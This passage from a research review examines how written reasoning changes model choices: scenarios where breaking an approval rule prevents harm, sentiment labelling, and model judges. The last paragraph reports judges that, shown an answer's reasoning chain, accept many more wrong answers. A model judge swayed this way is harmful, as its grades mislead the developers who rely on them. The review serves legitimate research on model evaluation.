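In most of these scenarios, the action that follows the norm also does less harm, so reasoning could be moving the model toward following norms or toward reducing harm. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built 264 scenarios in which these two aims conflict. A third party suffers a loss unless the model openly breaks a written approval procedure. The model can also contact the person who gives approval, which respects the rule but comes too late to prevent the loss.

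Reasoning made both models less likely to break the rule to protect the third party. The probability fell by 0.076 in OLMo-3, which mostly followed the procedure instead, and by 0.050 in Llama-3.1, which mostly contacted the approver. Llama-3.1's shift was about a seventh as large as in the original scenarios. This might mean that the harm influenced its choice, but the two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways.

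GPT-OSS-20B's choices changed far more often. When it had to choose immediately, it protected the third party in 140 of 258 scenarios. After reasoning at its default level, it did so in only 65. Counting every kind of switch, its choice changed in 134 scenarios, or 52 per cent. This isn't a clean measure of reasoning's effect, because a reasoning model may behave oddly when it has to answer without reasoning, and each reasoned choice came from a single run. But it shows that we can't assume from Madur's results that reasoning rarely changes moral choices in general.

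The change is also not clearly an improvement. Reblitz-Richardson read ten of the scenarios and chose to protect the third party in nine. Written reasoning moved these models toward the stated rule or toward asking permission, which is good only when the rule suits the case.

### Classifying sentiment

Classifying sentiment usually takes only a shallow weighing of clues in the text, so writing out the reasoning should add little. In *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis*, Zheng, Zhao and Li (2025) found that CoT had minimal impact and that the models relied mainly on the solved examples in the prompt.

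*Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) found that, on financial texts, direct answers matched human labels better than answers after CoT, and short chains matched them better than longer ones. This may be because people label such texts from a quick impression, while a model that keeps writing finds considerations the labellers ignored. If so, the model's label may be defensible even when it counts as an error.

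*Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compared how reasoning affects models on easier and harder sentiment tasks. It used F1, which combines the share of a category's items that a model finds with how often the model is right when it assigns that category. When models reasoned, their average F1 score out of 100 fell from 91.5 to 86.7 on film reviews and from 74.9 to 71.3 on Amazon reviews, but rose from 36.6 to 38.6 on GoEmotions, which requires identifying specific emotions.

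These averages, however, mix two kinds of comparison. In some, the same model ran with thinking on and off. In others, an ordinary model was compared with a version trained to imitate a reasoning model, and that training could itself have made the model worse at classification. In the on-and-off comparisons alone, thinking lowered the score in 36 to 57 per cent of cases on the simpler tasks and raised it in 12 of 14 on GoEmotions. So thinking doesn't reliably harm or help simple sentiment classification.

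### Grading answers

Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. Establishing the grounds for a grade can take far more work than establishing them for a sentiment label. Suppose a model answers that the ball is under cup 4 after twenty swaps. A judge can grade the answer's politeness from its wording, but to grade its correctness, the judge has to follow the swaps itself. If written steps mainly help with establishing grounds, they should help most with grades that require this kind of work.

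Several comparisons fit this prediction. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), models had to judge which code was correct. Those without a thinking mode scored below 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and thinking models did better. The paper attributes the difference largely to thinking models' ability to check their own work. But it compares different models, so differences in training could also explain part of the gap.

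*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) examined individual cases to see when reasoning improves a judge. Reasoning helped in mathematics and coding, where the judge had to check intermediate steps. On factual recall and short answers, judges with and without reasoning usually agreed. In some cases reasoning made the grade worse because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. These findings closely match the prediction, but they come from reading selected cases rather than from an experiment that varied the amount of checking.

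*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested how well small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, choose the better of two answers. On RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, thinking mode was about 10 points more accurate and used less than twice the computation. The gain was much larger than in any of the sentiment comparisons. RewardBench includes mathematics and code as well as ordinary chat, so the overall figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from working out correct answers.

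A better test would give the judge the correct answer in advance. If thinking helps only because the judge has to solve the problem, most of its advantage should then disappear. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* ran a similar test, giving non-thinking judges reference answers and, separately, grading rubrics or solved examples. They still generally did worse than thinking judges. This doesn't refute the prediction, because a small model may also need written steps to compare a long answer with the reference, but it suggests that thinking helps with more than finding the correct answer. The gains on GoEmotions and on moral questions also suggest this, since neither task has an answer that a judge could calculate.

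Reasoning in the text can also sway a judge without helping it check the answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), judges graded factual answers by Qwen3-8B, only 23.2 per cent of which were correct. They saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that had led to it. When Qwen3-8B itself was the judge, seeing the reasoning raised the share of answers it accepted from 57.8 to 88.0 per cent and lowered its accuracy from 58.2 to 33.2 per cent. Even GLM4-Z1-32B, the most accurate judge when it saw only the answers, accepted nearly twice as many with the reasoning visible. GPT-4o hardly changed. Most of these judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they could see the reasoning behind it.
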